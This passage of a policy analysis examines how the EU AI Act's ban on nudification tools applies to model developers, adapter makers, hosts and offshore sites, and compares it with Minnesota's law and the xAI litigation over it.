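Whether the ban covers a base-model developer depends on what it publishes. The ban applies to AI systems, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that releases bare weights might therefore fall outside the ban, while one that releases the same weights with a simple app falls inside it. That would reward developers for leaving the app, and the responsibility for it, to somebody else. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, and recital 12 mentions open-source releases, so the EU clearly did not intend to exempt every open release.

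If the ban does apply, its effect depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Switching off the separate classifier that came with Stable Diffusion probably would not count, so a developer could not rely on such a classifier alone. Retraining a model for days probably would. Adapters are the difficult case because a user can download and load one in a minute, yet it changes how the model's weights behave.

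A court could judge the modification by the user's effort. Loading an adapter would then be insignificant, and the developer would have to plan for it. If the court instead judged by how much the model changed, the developer would be responsible only for the model as released. The effort test fits the purpose of the ban better because it reflects what an ordinary offender can do, but it would make developers responsible for files that other people create after release, which no developer can test. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to test against the kinds of adapters that exist at release and deal with later ones under the duty to correct misuse.

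Recital 12 makes allowance for downloaded copies that a developer can no longer correct. Corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". The developer could still improve the next version, withdraw the official copy, or ask hosts to take down variants whose safeguards have been removed. The allowance applies to corrections after someone circumvents a safeguard and does not excuse a developer from building in safeguards before release.

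Someone who makes an adapter for sexual images of an actress has the purpose the EU wants to prohibit, but may not be a provider. An adapter is even less of a complete system than a base model. The AI Act also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A person who sells adapters meets that definition more clearly than a hobbyist who shares one for free.

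Existing guidance on general-purpose models offers only a loose analogy. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, a third is more than 300,000 times what the adapter in the earlier estimate needed, so a test based on computing would miss nearly every likeness adapter. A drafter who wants the law to cover people who make these adapters should name such files in it, as Britain's wording in effect does for child abuse material.

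A model host that only stores files probably has no duties under the ban. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It omits "making available", the AI Act's separate term for supplying a system that someone else has already placed on the market. The host still has its notice-based duties under the Digital Services Act.

The law is less clear for apps that the host runs on its own computers. Whoever publishes an image-editing Space on Hugging Face is probably its provider, and an editor that undresses people on a plain request, with no filter, seems a clear example of a foreseeable outcome without safeguards. But the publisher may be an anonymous volunteer, while Hugging Face controls the machines. A drafter could settle this by placing a duty on whoever runs the model as well as whoever offers the app. This would also cover compute providers that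 return finished pictures.

An offshore nudifier is the easiest of the four to classify. A pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent would not make it lawful, because under recital 12 a system intended for intimate material should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A site that verified consent this way could operate lawfully, for example to serve adult performers who license their own likeness. Most of the leading nudifiers were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day.

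### Reaching companies abroad

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company with European customers and assets has good reason to comply, since the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Euronews (2026) reported in May that national authorities would also be able to pull unsafe AI products from the market.

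The maximum is much lower for small companies, because the AI Act caps their fines at the lower of the two amounts. A small company that runs a nudifier and takes in €3 million a year would face a maximum fine of €210,000. With a 40% profit margin, it would earn €1.2 million, so it could pay the maximum every year and still make €990,000. In the deterrence formula, the sanction would be smaller than the gain even if punishment were certain. An order removing the site from the market would hurt the company far more, if search engines, payment companies and domain registries helped carry it out. A future law could require them to help once an authority has ruled against a named service.

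The Commission and national authorities split enforcement. The Commission supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, so it would be responsible for Grok on X. A national authority would normally supervise a nudifier that runs on another company's open-weight model. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

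### Minnesota's law and the free-speech objection

Minnesota adopted a nudification law in May 2026 that appears stricter than the EU's. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and that victims can sue for damages.

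On this description, liability depends on what users can make, and good safeguards may not be a defence. If a filter blocked 99.9% of a million attempts to undress people in images, an EU provider would probably have complied with its duty. In Minnesota, the 1,000 images that got through could cost the provider up to $500 million if each counted as a separate violation.

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on 27 July, a few days before the law took effect on 1 August. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech on the basis of its content and covers far more speech than necessary. Minnesota replied that the law was narrowly tailored to curb non-consensual sexual imagery, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports.

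On 4 September, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had waited too long by suing almost three months after the governor signed the law, and that it had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

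xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals put the law on hold during the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It may mean that the judges think xAI has a serious case, but it does not decide that the law is unconstitutional either. For a drafter elsewhere, the useful warning is practical. Minnesota's law was in force for only two months before a court suspended it, and a narrower law might have been easier to defend.

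The EU answers the free-expression objection mainly by limiting its ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Cartoons, medical simulations and pictures of invented adults remain lawful. Editing an existing intimate picture, for example to change the background, also remains lawful if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown. There is no separate exception for satire, so a realistic fake nude of a politician falls under point (ba) even if the maker intends it as a joke. This seems right, because the picture humiliates the politician whether or not anyone believes it.

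These limits also leave out some abuse, because the ban does not cover realistic pictures of a partly undressed adult that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or revealing clothes, and such pictures can be humiliating without meeting the definition. A broader definition would protect more women but would also threaten swimwear advertisers, virtual fitting rooms and ordinary fashion photography. Platforms' own rules against harassment may handle these cases better, because a moderator can consider who made the picture and why.

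### Open-source developers, small companies and payment firms

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, has warned about liability for open-source developers. A volunteer who publishes an image model has no legal department and no way to monitor users, and may decide that publishing is not worth the risk. The EU replies that developers need only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system, and do not have to guard against significant technical modification. That is fair in principle, but it reassures volunteers only if they can tell what "reasonable" and "significant" mean.

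The guidelines could give developers more certainty by listing steps that are enough for an open release. These might include filtering sexual images out of the training data, testing the model under hostile fine-tuning on a fixed budget, publishing the results, and telling hosts about known variants that remove the safeguards. A developer who took these steps would not be liable for later modifications by others. The list would need regular updates, since a filter that was state of the art in 2026 may be poor by 2028. It would also protect some developers whose models people go on to abuse, which is necessary to keep open development possible.

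Safety duties can also favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If testing a model costs $500,000, that is 50 cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $50 per customer for one with 10,000. Sharing the cost is better than exempting small companies, which would also exempt nudifiers, since they are small too. A public body could fund standard tests and filters, or a large host could test every image app it runs, so that developers do not have to pay.

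When pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban likeness models, its users had no public authority to appeal to. A vague legal duty would give these companies even more reason to refuse lawful businesses. A narrow duty to refuse only services that an authority had found in breach of the legal ban might work better, because a lawful seller could challenge the finding in court. However, a nudifier could keep taking card payments until the authority reached its decision. Emergency orders with a quick review would shorten this delay in the most obvious cases.

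### Safe harbours for testing

A company cannot prove that its safeguards work without trying to defeat them, and for child abuse material the attempt may itself be a crime. The EU's point (bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a lawful reason to make such material. Under Recital 13, such reasons include legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. But the defence depends on national law, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be risky in another. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce this material, which would give testers more certainty than a defence they can use only once accused.

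The EU ban leaves room for realistic tests with images of adults, because point (ba) applies only when the person depicted has not consented. It would not prohibit the tests with donated photographs that Mantzarlis proposes, if the donors explicitly agreed to them. If a site undresses a donor without checking for consent, the researcher has good evidence that it lacks the safeguard recital 12 requires, and nobody has become a victim. The researcher might still breach the site's terms of use or data protection law, for example by sending intimate data to an unknown company abroad. A safe harbour should cover testers who register with an authority, obtain written consent, keep the images secure and delete them afterwards. It should also stop companies from suing these testers for breaching their terms.
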